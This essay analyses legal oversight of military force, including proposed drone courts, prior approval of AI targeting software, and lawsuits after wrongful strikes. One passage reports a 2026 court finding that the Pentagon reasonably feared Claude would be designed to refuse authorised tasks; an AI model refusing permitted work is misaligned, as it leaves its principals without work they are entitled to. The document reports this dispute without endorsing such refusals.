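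That division also weakens Vladeck's objection that an emergency exception would "swallow the rule" because opportunities to strike are often brief. If someone has been on a list for two months, officials could have asked the court about him weeks earlier, so a brief opportunity to hit him does not justify using the exception. For real surprises, Guiora and Brand's emergency procedure would at least leave a sworn record of why officials thought they could not wait, though Guiora and Brand admitted that officials might abuse it.

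### Secret hearings and reluctant judges

Johnson expected that a secret court that heard only the government's side would approve almost every request, and that the public would start calling it a rubber stamp. Brand and his colleagues agree that this happened to the surveillance court, which they say granted 99.9% of requests. The judges may simply have trusted the government, but the rate could also be high because officials can correct an application after the court's staff criticise it, and may never submit their worst ones.

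A lawyer for the target would help, since she could point out, for example, that two intelligence reports came from the same informant. But she could not ask her client where he was on the day of an alleged meeting. Her cross-examination would mostly reveal weaknesses in the government's file and might miss an innocent explanation that only the target knew.

Even a well-informed judge might hesitate to refuse a strike, because if the target then bombed an airport, everyone would know she had blocked it, whereas the innocence of a stranger killed abroad may never become known. Chesney expected judges to defer to officials for this kind of reason. Vladeck (2013), in *Why a "Drone Court" Won't Work*, warned that such approvals would make doubtful killings look more lawful than they were. Brand and his colleagues called this dismissive of judges and pointed to a recent ruling against the government's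 collection of telephone records. That ruling does show independence, but stopping the collection of records is much less frightening for a judge than blocking a strike on a suspected bomber.

Some judges don't want the job. Chesney recalled that John Robertson, a retired federal judge who strongly supported judicial checks in security cases, was hostile to judges issuing death warrants.

### The incentive not to know

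Proposals also differ on whom the court should protect. Johnson thought a court only for American citizens might hear less than one case a year, but other countries would ask why their citizens deserved less protection. If the court covered everyone targeted away from a battlefield, a judge might need an office in the Pentagon and round-the-clock access to intelligence staff. Somin suggested starting with citizens and perhaps adding a faster procedure for foreigners. Alberto Gonzales, a former attorney general, also proposed a limited review for citizens. Vladeck (2014) replied that a target's nationality does not affect whether judges are competent to review the attack.

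Johnson warned that a court reviewing only strikes on American citizens would give the people planning a strike a reason not to find out whether the target was American. Armed forces may lawfully attack a truck full of explosives without knowing who is driving it. Under such a court, they would have to stop and ask a judge if they learned that the driver was American.

Software could make it easier for an army to avoid court approval for attacks on named people. The army might program a drone to recognise weapons or vehicles and never compare faces with a list of names. Extending the rule to people of every nationality would remove the incentive not to find out a driver's nationality, but the army could still describe the target as a truck. The law could reduce this problem by requiring officials to make reasonable efforts to identify people and to record the results. It would still have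 to exempt unidentified fighters on a battlefield, because otherwise the court would have to approve almost every attack in the war.

### The constitutional objections

The US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies", which normally means disputes between opposing parties. Search warrants seem to break this rule because only the police appear before the judge. Vladeck explains that courts accept them partly because the person searched can usually challenge the warrant later, at trial or in a lawsuit. The surveillance court relies on the same reasoning, although it fits less well there because many people never learn of the surveillance. The reasoning does not fit a "drone warrant", because the target will be dead and supporters want the court to make later proceedings unnecessary.

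Brand and his colleagues called this a "macabre logic". They argued that if a killing leaves nothing to try afterwards, the hearing beforehand matters more. This moral argument is powerful, but it does not quite answer the legal one, because a decision's importance does not by itself give a federal court the power to make it. Their stronger answer is that a lawyer for the target would oppose the government at the hearing. Vladeck doubted that a lawyer who could not contact her client would really be representing him. No court has had to resolve the dispute, because Congress has never created a drone court.

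The Constitution also makes the president commander-in-chief. Johnson argued that the president can delegate the power to fight within the chain of command but cannot give part of it to judges, and that Congress cannot take it from him. Vladeck is less attached to presidential power, but thought it troubling to forbid a president to use force in the nation's defence until a judge agreed. Guiora and Brand relied on Supreme Court decisions that gave judges a role in reviewing the detention of terrorism suspects. But reviewing a detention does not delay a military operation, because the suspect is already in custody and stays there during the review.

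Jameel Jaffer, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, opposed the court for almost the opposite reason. He argued that nobody has time to ask a judge when a threat is truly imminent, so a court that reviews strikes in advance must deal mostly with people who pose no imminent threat, and its approval would make killing them seem normal. He preferred open hearings after a strike, with lawyers on both sides. Vladeck also wanted judges to review strikes afterwards, but he expected most of these cases to remain highly secret. Chesney would choose prior approval if judges had to be involved at all, because officials want to know beforehand that nobody will sue them.

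Jaffer's argument is strongest outside war, where international law generally permits killing only to stop an imminent danger. In an armed conflict, the law allows attacks on enemy fighters whether or not they are about to strike, so planned attacks will happen with or without a court. The Opinio Juris article accepts this but argues that a court is the wrong remedy, because the law of war already requires armed forces to train, command and discipline their members so that attacks are lawful. That duty does not exclude an outside check, and a large and experienced military can still put the wrong building on its target list, as happened with the school in Minab.

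### British and Dutch approval of surveillance

Britain and the Netherlands combine a minister's decision with independent approval. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister who wants to intercept someone's communications must first decide that this is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve the warrant before it takes effect. She reviews the minister's conclusions by the standards a court would use to review a government decision, rather than substituting her own preferences. The minister can appeal a refusal to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who leads the judicial commissioners. In urgent cases surveillance can begin before a commissioner approves it, but she must decide within three working days, and the surveillance must stop if she refuses.

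The Dutch intelligence services also need a minister's permission to use their most intrusive powers. Since 2018, a three-member board known as the TIB has checked whether that permission is lawful, and at least two of its members must have experience as judges. If the board finds the permission unlawful, the permission lapses. Urgent operations can start before the board's review. In 2024 a temporary law moved part of the control over some cyber operations from prior approval to supervision during the operation, because the services had complained that they could not adapt quickly enough when hackers changed their methods.

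Both systems leave the political decision with a minister who answers to parliament, but a separate person can block it. The same arrangement would suit a target list. A defence minister could propose a name, and a commissioner could check whether the evidence supported it. Approving targets would also resemble approving surveillance because in both cases officials must use secret intelligence to explain who a person is and why he is dangerous.

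But a missile strike, unlike a wiretap, cannot be undone. If a commissioner decides on Wednesday that Monday's urgent wiretap was unjustified, the service can switch it off and destroy the recordings. A strike can also kill people near the target, and whether it is proportionate can change if someone walks into the room at the last second. An approval procedure designed for reversible decisions may therefore need a stricter standard of evidence for strikes, as well as a commander who checks the surroundings immediately before firing.

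### How many judges a war would need

American forces reportedly selected 1,000 targets on the first day of the war against Iran. If a judge spent one hour on each, reviewing them all that day would take 125 judges working eight hours each. The surveillance court has 11 judges. If all of them spent eight hours that day on nothing else, each target would get about five minutes of one judge's time.

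A long campaign would need fewer judges each day, but for weeks. According to an Airwars count cited by Just Security, American and Israeli forces struck 17,000 targets in Iran over 40 days, an average of 425 a day.

| Judge's time per target | Judges sitting at all times, 1,000 targets a day | Judges sitting at all times, 425 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4 | 2 |
| 1 hour | 42 | 18 |
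| 4 hours | 167 | 71 |

Guiora and Brand's procedure would take closer to four hours, because a lawyer would question several witnesses. The total burden would be greater still, because each case would need more than one judge and would take analysts and commanders away from their work.

The judges' workload looks much more manageable if the military prepares its targets in advance. If 1,000 one-hour reviews were spread over the 79 days that officials reportedly took to approve a drone target, there would be fewer than 13 a day, which two judges could handle. But an early approval can go out of date. A judge who approved the Minab site from the military's own file would have seen a Revolutionary Guard facility, as the targeting staff did. To find out otherwise, she would have needed to ask when someone had last looked at the site, or to hear from a lawyer who had searched for it on an online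 map.

A court could also review only the doubtful targets. If 5% of 1,000 targets needed a judge because they were close to homes or relied on old images, the 50 hours of hearings would take seven judges about a working day. But someone would first have to sort the targets, and if they used the same outdated database, the school would probably not have been among the 50.

### Approving a type of use

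A court could avoid much of this work by approving how a force may use a system instead of approving each strike. Under a 2008 law, the surveillance court similarly reviewed the rules agencies used to choose foreign targets for a large surveillance programme. It did this once a year, without approving each target.

For an autonomous weapon, the order could specify a category of target, an area and period of use, and a limit on errors. In the earlier example, drones search for armoured vehicles over farmland, and their software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target. They would make an average of 0.2 mistakes when searching 40 square kilometres, so a court that allowed no more than 0.1 per mission would limit the search to 20 square kilometres.

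The judge would then ask how the army knew the error rate. To be 95% confident that it was no higher than one in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 tests without a mistake, on vehicles and farmland like those the drones would meet. If they had tested only in the desert, she could refuse permission or reduce the area. The order should expire when engineers retrain the software, unless the new version passes the same tests.

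The judge should limit the total number of expected mistakes as well as the error rate. A Senate bill by Elissa Slotkin would let the defence secretary waive the bill's ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate was no higher than that of human operators, according to Just Security. But software can select many more targets than people can, so it can make more mistakes even with a lower error rate. People who choose 100 targets with a 5% error rate make five mistakes, while software that chooses 1,000 targets with a 3% error rate makes 30.

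Judges are better suited to this kind of approval than to decisions about a changing battlefield. Johnson noted that they are used to applying the law to a settled set of facts, and test results, maps and maximum flight times stay fairly settled. Judges would need technical advisers, but they already rely on experts in cases about medicines and aircraft. Unlike the legal review before fielding, the approval would also come from outside the organisation that wants the weapon.

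Nobody can judge proportionality for a whole category of targets. A judge who approves "armoured vehicles" has not considered the tank parked outside a clinic, so the order would have to state that the commander must still judge the proportionality of each strike. Otherwise she might treat the court's permission as a defence for any strike the order covers. Approving categories would also worsen the constitutional problem in the United States, because a lawyer would have no particular target to represent. Vladeck already finds it hard to reconcile the surveillance court's review of whole programmes with the reasoning that justifies ordinary warrants. A specialist board like the Dutch one may therefore be easier to set up than a court, at least in countries whose constitutions allow it to bind the military.

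No one appears to have published a proposal since 2024 to require court approval for military AI. The 2026 Senate bills give the decision to people other than judges. Kirsten Gillibrand's would require senior Pentagon officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI, MeriTalk reports. Adam Schiff's would make a "designated commander" answer for each engagement or class of engagements. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act Text* (2026) defines this person as the highest-ranking commissioned officer with command authority over the weapon. A "class of engagements" is close to what a court could approve in advance, but the bill gives judges no such role. A bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed comes closest to outside permission. It would exempt some closely supervised weapons from its review requirements if the defence secretary found them safer than the alternatives and Congress, once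 notified, did not object.

### Where prior approval could work

Court approval is best suited to planned strikes on a named person. The evidence takes weeks to gather, the main questions are who he is and what he has done, and a mistake in the file can kill an innocent man. If software proposed his name, a judge could require evidence that did not come from the software. She could also ask what share of people to whom the software gave similar scores had turned out to be civilians, and refuse approval if the army did not know. Her approval should allow the army to keep him on the target list for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, and should lapse if new information casts doubt on his identity.

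Buildings that a military lists as targets long before a war are also suitable for approval in advance. A commissioner could check samples of the list in peacetime, and could order staff to remove every site whose images were more than a year old until someone had reviewed it again. This would need only a few reviewers and would not delay attacks already under way.

Court approval is much less suitable for attacks on moving forces. A column of tanks might reach a village while a judge was still reading about it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous military system may act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. A judge is even further from the fighting than the commander, and at most could approve the type of weapon and the limits of its search before the battle.

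Missile defence leaves no time for a hearing, since even the officer on the ship may have only six seconds to decide. An emergency procedure would not help much, because the crew would have to send the court a sworn statement after every launch. While the ship was still in port, a judge could review the rules for switching on automatic fire, including whether they kept airliners' routes clear, but the crew would then have to deal with the missiles without asking the court.

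## Court cases after force has been used

A family that loses someone in a wrongful strike can try to sue without waiting for a general to open an inquiry or a prosecutor to bring charges. In a civil case, it usually has to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true. Even so, courts have seldom decided whether a particular strike was lawful.

Suppose the drone in the earlier example, which destroyed a construction crane because software had labelled it a rocket launcher, also killed the crane's driver. His daughter sues the state that launched the drone. Before any judge looks at the 16-month-old satellite image, she must show that she may bring the case, that the state has agreed to face such claims, and that the dispute is one that courts may decide. She must then obtain evidence the government may call secret, prove fault, and ask for a remedy the court has the power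 to grant.

### Who may sue

American federal courts hear a case only if the person suing has standing, which means that they have suffered an injury or are about to, and that a judgment could help them. In August 2010 Nasser al-Aulaqi sued to stop the United States from killing his son Anwar, the cleric who died in a drone strike a year later. The father asked the court to forbid the killing unless Anwar posed a concrete, specific and imminent threat that officials could not stop by other means.

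In *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama* (2010), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed a suit that a father had brought on behalf of his son, Anwar. A father can sue as a "next friend" if his son cannot go to court himself and the father is truly dedicated to the son's interests. According to Georgetown Law's *al-Aulaqi v. Obama*, a summary of the opinion, the father met neither condition. Bates thought Anwar could have come to court, because the government had promised not to use lethal force if he surrendered peacefully. Anwar had also said that he would never surrender, and nothing suggested that he wanted an American judge's help. Bates was uneasy about the result and asked why officials needed a judge's approval to spy on an American abroad when, in the government's view, no judge could examine a decision to kill him.

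Standing is a smaller obstacle after a death, because the heirs have plainly suffered a loss. But they have to know whom to sue. When an air strike devastated part of the Iraqi town of Hawija in 2015, survivors waited more than four years to learn that the aircraft was Dutch. If several allies share targeting software, the crane driver's daughter might not know whose drone killed her father, or that software was involved.

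### The state's immunity

Someone suing over a military attack would normally have to do so in the attacking state's courts. International law prevents one country's judges from hearing most claims about what another country's armed forces did in war, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in 2012 in a dispute between Germany and Italy.

In US courts, too, people can sue the United States only where it has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims for many injuries that government employees cause through negligence, but it excludes those arising from combatant activities "during time of war". It also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, which alone would bar most claims by families of people killed in strikes on land.

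Families of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued over the USS Vincennes's downing of the plane, and the exclusion for combat decided the case. In *Koohi v. United States*, Reinhardt (1992) wrote for a federal appeals court in California that a "time of war" can exist without a declaration by Congress. It was enough that the American navy had been fighting Iranian boats and destroying oil platforms for months. The families also sued under a law on naval vessels that contains no such exclusion, but the court read one into it.

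Reinhardt gave three reasons why Congress would want the exclusion. Fear of lawsuits could make sailors too cautious when they need to be bold. War harms countless innocent people, so it would make little sense to compensate only the few harmed by negligence. And few Americans would want to punish service members for trying to protect their own lives. The court therefore looked at "the nature of the act and not the manner of its performance", so it made no difference whether the crew had been careful or whether their missiles were "smart" or dumb.

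If a court applied this reasoning to the crane, the most revealing parts of the log would be legally irrelevant. The daughter could prove that the officer had the file open for only 48 seconds and never looked at the second page, and she would still lose. The argument about caution was fairly convincing for a captain who had less than five minutes to decide. It is much weaker for a building or a crane that staff listed weeks earlier, when Congress should want more caution. But the act does not distinguish between the two situations, and only Congress can change that.

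### Questions that judges leave to government

Under the political question doctrine, American courts refuse to decide disputes that belong to Congress or the president. *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama* describes the two most important signs of such a dispute: the Constitution assigns the matter to another branch, or judges lack a workable standard for deciding it.

Judges disagreed about whether the political question doctrine barred claims over Flight 655. In *Nejad v. United States*, Tashima (1989) considered claims by relatives of four passengers and concluded that courts cannot judge whether a crew took reasonable care in combat. Reinhardt, in *Koohi*, thought that they could. He pointed out that in 1900 the Supreme Court had examined the navy's wartime seizure of two Spanish fishing boats and ordered their return. He added that a claim for damages interferes with the government less than a request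 for an order telling it how to fight. The doctrine therefore did not bar the families' claims in *Koohi*, but the claims failed because of immunity.

The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many national security cases, takes a stricter view. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a Sudanese factory that officials linked to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons. The owners said it made medicine, and they sued. Griffith (2010), writing for the court, rejected their claims, holding that judges may decide a purely legal question, such as whether the government had authority to act, but not whether an attack was wise or mistaken.

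The bin Ali Jaber family lost their case because of this precedent. On 29 August 2012 four missiles struck the Yemeni village of Khashamir, killing Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had just preached against al-Qaeda, and his relative Waleed, a policeman. They had gone to meet three strangers who were looking for Salem. The family believed an American drone had targeted the strangers in a "signature strike", an attack on unidentified people whose behaviour looks suspicious. The family said the operators could have struck earlier, while the strangers were alone in the countryside, but waited until Salem and Waleed had joined them.

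The court had to assume all this was true but still dismissed the case in 2017. Brown explained in *Ahmed Salem Bin Ali Jaber v. United States of America* that the family was asking judges to decide whether an urgent military purpose justified the strike and whether the risk to bystanders was excessive. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November, according to the American Society of International Law. Loeb (2017) accepted in *The DC Circuit Refuses to Adjudicate TVPA Claim* that the decision followed precedent, but thought the court was wrong to refuse a claim under the Torture Victim Protection Act, in which Congress had allowed lawsuits over extrajudicial killings.

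Military lawyers apply the rule of proportionality every week, and war-crimes courts have applied it to commanders, so it is hard to accept that no standard exists for deciding whether civilian harm was excessive. The better argument for judicial restraint is that judges know less than commanders about the enemy and have no intelligence staff of their own. That is a good reason to give commanders some leeway, but a weaker reason to refuse to hear the case.

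Brown, who wrote the court's opinion, added a separate one expressing her doubts. She thought the doctrine sensible for a rare, exceptional attack but "wholly inadequate" for a standard procedure that officials repeat hundreds or thousands of times. She also called congressional oversight "a joke". Her concern about repeated procedures applies even more strongly to software. A commander who accepts every recommendation with a confidence of 0.80 or more has adopted a procedure that may affect 1,000 targets before anyone examines the first mistake.

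### Secret evidence

The American government can withhold military secrets from a civil case. Under the Supreme Court's 1953 decision in *United States v. Reynolds*, the head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and make a formal claim. The judge then decides whether the claim is justified, if possible without seeing the secret. If the judge accepts the claim, the case can sometimes continue with other evidence, but otherwise it has to end.

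*Reynolds* concerned the crash of an air force bomber that was testing secret equipment. The government refused to give the victims' widows its accident report. A victim's daughter found the declassified report in 2000. It described maintenance failures but contained little, if anything, about the equipment. This suggests that judges should read a document before they accept that it is too sensitive to use.

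The doctrine has already protected the makers of an automated defence system. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The estate of one sailor sued companies involved with the ship's weapons, including the Phalanx, an automated gun that had not stopped the missiles. A federal appeals court ended the case in 1991 because nobody could show how the gun should have performed without revealing secrets about its design and the ship's rules of engagement.

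Governments would probably make similar claims about targeting software, since an enemy could exploit its error rates. But the crane driver's daughter needs much less information, and the date of the satellite image and the 48 seconds reveal almost nothing about how the software works. A lawyer with security clearance could examine the rest, as lawyers for Guantánamo detainees do. Britain has allowed a version of this in civil cases since 2013. A judge hears the secret evidence in a closed session, where a special advocate represents the claimant but generally cannot discuss that evidence with her. That restriction is a serious handicap, but the procedure at least lets somebody challenge the government's account.

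### Proving fault

A court that reaches the facts will usually ask whether someone failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure caused the death. It should judge the officer by what she knew or could have found out at the time, not by later evidence such as a photograph the army obtained the next day.

Good records could make causation manageable to prove, though it sounds like the harder part. Suppose test cases confirm the earlier figures, that officers catch 80% of wrong targets in a 30-minute review but only 20% in a one-minute review. Out of 100 wrong targets, 80 get past the short review. If the longer review would have caught the same 20 plus 60 more, it would have stopped 60 of those 80, or 75%. On these invented figures, a longer review would more likely than not have saved the crane driver.

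A judge might still want evidence about this particular crane, because its case could differ greatly from the average. The newer image may have been so poor that no reviewer would have noticed the mistake. To test this, investigators could give the same file to officers who had not seen it, allow them 30 minutes and count how many rejected it. The daughter would also have to show that a one-minute review was unreasonable, which depends on how urgent the attack seemed. If the army thought the launcher was about to fire, it may have been able to spare only a minute.

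### Claims against companies

The families in *Koohi* also sued the companies that built Aegis, the automated defence system on the Vincennes, claiming that defects in its design had helped the crew mistake the airliner for a fighter. Private companies do not share the state's immunity, but Reinhardt held that the exclusion for combat still barred the claim. He reasoned that the United States owed no duty of care to the people against whom it directed force in an authorised operation, and that imposing one on the manufacturers would undermine the exclusion.

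As a result, no court ever examined why the display failed to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. That is unfortunate, because the reasons for protecting the crew apply poorly to the engineers, who had years to design the display and were not under attack. In defence of the ruling, a manufacturer that faced claims from every foreign victim would raise its prices, so the government would end up paying for claims that Congress had excluded. A company may also have little say over where the navy sends a ship or how well it trains the crew.

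The scope of this protection today depends partly on *Hencely v. Fluor*, which the Supreme Court heard in November 2025. The case concerned a soldier injured by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan. The question was whether the same exclusion protects a contractor accused of breaking the military's instructions, which the makers of Aegis were not accused of doing.

Manufacturers also have a defence that does not depend on combat. Since 1988 the Supreme Court has protected a company from design claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Upholds Dismissal of Marine Helicopter Crash Suit* describes how this defence protected the makers of an Osprey aircraft that crashed after its engine took in sand during a landing.

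This defence may fit machine-learning software less well. The Pentagon can approve a drawing of an engine part, but if it asks only for software that recognises rocket launchers 95% of the time, the company chooses the training pictures and much else. A court could reasonably doubt that the Pentagon had approved the feature that failed. A company that knew its software confused cranes with launchers and did not warn the Pentagon would lose the defence. In the United States, however, the daughter would probably lose under *Koohi* before a judge reached either point.

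The 2026 litigation between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerns procurement, and no judge in these cases had to decide who is responsible for a strike. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in March under two different laws, after it refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation because it violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company would design Claude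 to refuse authorised tasks. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing. The outcome may affect which limits a supplier can put on military software.

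### What a court can order

The al-Aulaqi and bin Ali Jaber families asked American courts for three remedies and obtained none. In *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*, Nasser al-Aulaqi sought an order to prevent a killing. Judge Bates wrote that even if the law allowed such an order against the defence secretary, he would use his discretion to refuse it because the matter was so sensitive. After Anwar's death, the family sought damages from officials, and in 2014 another judge found that no existing law gave them that remedy. The bin Ali Jaber family asked only for a declaration that the strike had been unlawful.

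Governments sometimes pay without a court judgment. Yemen gave the bin Ali Jaber family about $55,000. Brown recounts that a Yemeni security official later offered a relative $100,000. The official first said the money came from the United States, but took this back when the relative asked him to put it in writing. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died on Flight 655, as part of a settlement with Iran and without accepting legal liability. Money matters to people who have lost a parent or a home, but nobody had to explain the decision to use force as part of these payments.

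### Israel's ruling on targeted killings

In December 2006 Israel's Supreme Court took a very different view of what judges can decide. Two human-rights groups had challenged the government's policy of killing suspected militants in the West Bank and Gaza. Israeli courts let public-interest groups bring important questions about whether the government is obeying the law, so the two groups did not need to represent a particular victim. In the main opinion, Aharon Barak, the court's recently retired president, rejected the argument that judges should stay out of decisions about combat, reasoning that whether the law permits a killing is a legal question even if the answer has political consequences.

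The court allowed targeted killing only under certain conditions. It held that militants are civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Before attacking, the army must have thoroughly verified information about who the person is and what he has done. It may not kill him if it can arrest him without too much danger to its soldiers or to civilians, and the expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate. After each attack, an independent investigation must examine whether the army identified the target correctly and what happened. Judges leave the choice of military means to the commander and ask only whether a reasonable commander could have made it.

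This division of work is sensible because a judge does not need to know how to fly a drone to decide what evidence the law requires before someone uses one. Brown cited the case as a sign that courts in other democracies supervise such killings, but cautiously wrote that they "play (or seem to play)" this role.

A court can lay down good rules for a policy and still offer very little to the people harmed by a particular strike. In 2002 an Israeli jet dropped a one-tonne bomb on the Gaza home of Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, and killed at least 13 civilians, many of them children. A special commission, which reported only in 2011, blamed faulty intelligence for the failure to foresee how many civilians would die, and found no crime. People in Gaza also have little prospect of damages. A 2012 law bars claims by residents of territory that the Israeli government has declared hostile, and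 Israel's Supreme Court upheld it in 2022.

### Kunduz and Ramstein

German judges have examined the facts of a strike more closely. On 4 September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein, a German commander in Afghanistan, ordered American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. The tankers were stuck on a sandbank near Kunduz, and villagers had come to collect fuel. Some estimates of the death toll exceed 100, and many of the dead were civilians. An informant had told Klein's staff by telephone that everyone there was an insurgent.

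A father who had lost two sons and a woman who had lost her husband sued the German state. A court in Bonn studied the jets' infrared video before dismissing their claims in 2013. The Federal Court of Justice upheld the dismissal in 2016. It held that the German law on compensation for officials' mistakes does not cover combat abroad. It also found that Klein had not broken his duties, since he had used the sources available to him and could not have recognised the civilians. In 2020 the Constitutional Court declined to take up a complaint about the decision but questioned whether the compensation law excludes combat abroad. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that Germany's criminal investigation of Klein had been adequate.

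The finding about Klein's duties matters more for AI. A software label resembles the informant's telephone calls, because the officer receives a confident statement and cannot see all the evidence behind it. The German judges asked whether Klein could reasonably rely on what he had been told, and they could ask the same about a score of 0.81. Critics of the Kunduz ruling would reply that Klein could have ordered the jets to fly low over the sandbank as a warning, as the pilots suggested. An officer with a doubtful software label often has a similar option, such as sending another drone to look.

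The bin Ali Jaber family also sued the German government, seeking to make it stop the United States from using the American air base at Ramstein for unlawful strikes in Yemen. A satellite station at the base relays signals between drones and their crews. In 2019 a court in Münster ordered the government to check whether American strikes complied with international law and, if necessary, to press for compliance. A higher court overturned the order in 2020.

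The Constitutional Court rejected the family's complaint in July 2025 but accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad. The duty requires a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious danger that another state will systematically violate international law that protects life. The judges found no such danger in the evidence, and they allowed the government considerable freedom to treat America's legal views as tenable. A single mistake about a crane would therefore not be enough to create the duty, but a long record of similar mistakes by the same software might be, if its data passed through a German base.

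### British claims about equipment

In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the families of British soldiers who had died in Iraq sued over the soldiers' equipment. One group of claims arose from a 2003 incident in which a British tank crew mistook another British tank for an enemy and fired on it. These claimants argued that the ministry should have provided technology to identify friendly vehicles and better training in recognising them. Other families blamed the ministry for using Land Rovers with too little protection against roadside bombs.

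The ministry relied on combat immunity, which protects British forces from negligence claims over what they do in battle. The Supreme Court refused, by four votes to three, to extend it at that early stage of the case to decisions about equipment and training made far from the fighting. The dissenting judges feared that courts would second-guess how Britain prepares for war. The majority thought a judge should hear the evidence before deciding which decisions were too close to combat, or too political, for a court to examine.

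The majority's approach suits automated weapons because many of the important decisions about them are made before the battle. Suppose British software mistakes a friendly jet for a missile. The court might not question a captain who had six seconds to react, but it could ask why the ministry had bought the software without testing it on friendly jets. The crew's families would still have to prove negligence. The ministry settled the Land Rover claims and apologised in 2017, so no judge decided at trial how to balance the soldiers' safety against cost and urgency.

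Foreign victims cannot easily use this route. In 2017 the Supreme Court held that British courts will not hear some foreigners' claims over acts the government authorised in military operations abroad. Since 2021 a law has also set a six-year limit on most claims about overseas operations. That would be a short time for a family that needs four years to find out whose aircraft was involved.

### Hawija and reliance on an ally

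In June 2015, a Dutch F-16 bombed a factory in Hawija where the Islamic State group was making car bombs. The strike set off the explosives inside, destroying much of the surrounding district and killing at least 70 civilians. The Dutch military had relied heavily on American intelligence and an American estimate of the likely damage, although a Dutch officer could have vetoed the attack.

Survivors and relatives sued the Dutch state in The Hague. They argued that the state should have foreseen the second explosion and known that civilians lived nearby. The government replied that the attack was lawful on the information it had. The case was still undecided in January 2025, when an official inquiry criticised the ministry for depending so much on its ally and failing to inform parliament properly. The ministry had believed video from the mission was lost, but found footage two months later.

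Any country that acts on an ally's software could face the main legal issue here. If the Dutch officer could reject a target, he should have to explain what he checked before accepting it. But he may have had no access to the sources behind the estimate, and the ally may refuse to let a foreign court see them. A state that cannot get this information in time could refuse the mission. Its decision to join such operations may deserve more scrutiny than the officer's decision to accept the target.

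### What judges could examine after an AI-assisted strike

The table applies the reasoning in each case to a strike that software recommended. Hawija appears with the question that the claimants raised.

| Case | What a judge could examine | Records she would need |
|---|---|---|
| *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama* | Whether a relative may sue for someone on a target list, but hardly the listing itself | Evidence of the listing and of what the person wants |
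| *Bin Ali Jaber* | Whether officials had legal authority to use the system, but not whether the strike was justified | Statutes, approvals and waivers |
| *Koohi* | Whether the strike was combat in time of war | Orders showing the purpose of the strike |
| Israel, 2006 | Whether the rules for accepting recommendations demand enough verification | Confidence thresholds, verification rules and the later inquiry's file |
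| Kunduz | Whether the officer reasonably relied on what she saw | Video, radio recordings and the decision log |
| Ramstein | Whether the host government ignored systematic violations by its ally | Results of many strikes, and the two governments' correspondence |
| *Smith* | Whether the ministry bought or tested the software carelessly | Test reports, warnings and purchasing decisions |
| Hawija | Whether the state could rely on an ally's analysis | The ally's estimate and notes by the officer with the veto |

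The state being sued holds nearly all of these records, and may have lost some or never made them. Judges can respond by requiring the state to justify its attack. The district court in The Hague did this in November 2022, in a case about the Dutch bombing of a walled compound near Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007. The state said the compound was a military target but could not adequately show why its forces had thought so at the time, and the court held it liable. If other courts followed this approach, a government that kept no log of an AI-assisted strike would risk losing the case. Applying the rule to records that the enemy had destroyed would be unfair, but a ministry can usually protect records on its own server.

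### Damages of one dollar

Vladeck, who opposed a drone court, wants Congress to let victims or their heirs sue after a strike for nominal damages, which Vladeck put at $1 in 2013. The point of the case would be the judge's finding that the strike was unlawful. A year later, Vladeck, in *Targeted Killing and Judicial Review*, explained how the law could remove most of the obstacles:

- Congress would create an express right to sue and waive the state's immunity.
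- The United States would replace individual officers as the defendant.
- Lawyers with security clearance would argue over the secret evidence, and the government could not end the case by invoking state secrets.
- A federal judge in Washington would decide the case without a jury.
- The claimant would win by showing that the strike violated the Constitution, laws or treaties of the United States.

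The proposal has clear advantages over approval beforehand because it doesn't delay attacks and the judge can examine what happened. Judges already do this when they decide whether a police officer was entitled to shoot. The proposal also answers much of the reasoning in *Koohi*, because a sailor who knows the treasury may have to pay $1 has little reason to hesitate in battle.

Damages of $1 also raise doubts about deterrence. Vladeck expects officials to be more careful once a judgment has established that a certain kind of strike is illegal, but he offers no evidence that a $1 judgment would have this effect. It might influence the army's lawyers, who would have to take the ruling into account when they advised on the next attack. It would probably have less effect on a general who regarded it as a minor nuisance. Families would also struggle to find lawyers for years of secret litigation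 over $1, so Congress would have to pay the legal fees of families who won.

The political question doctrine is a more serious problem. In *Bin Ali Jaber*, the court repeated that even a law providing for judicial review cannot make judges decide a political question. Vladeck thinks the Constitution allows some review of military force, but the appeals court in Washington might disagree, and he would send every case to that city. Congress could improve claimants' chances by setting definite duties, such as checking an image less than a year old before a strike. Judges may leave it to the president to decide whether a strike was justified, but whether someone made the required check is much closer to the questions they answer every day.

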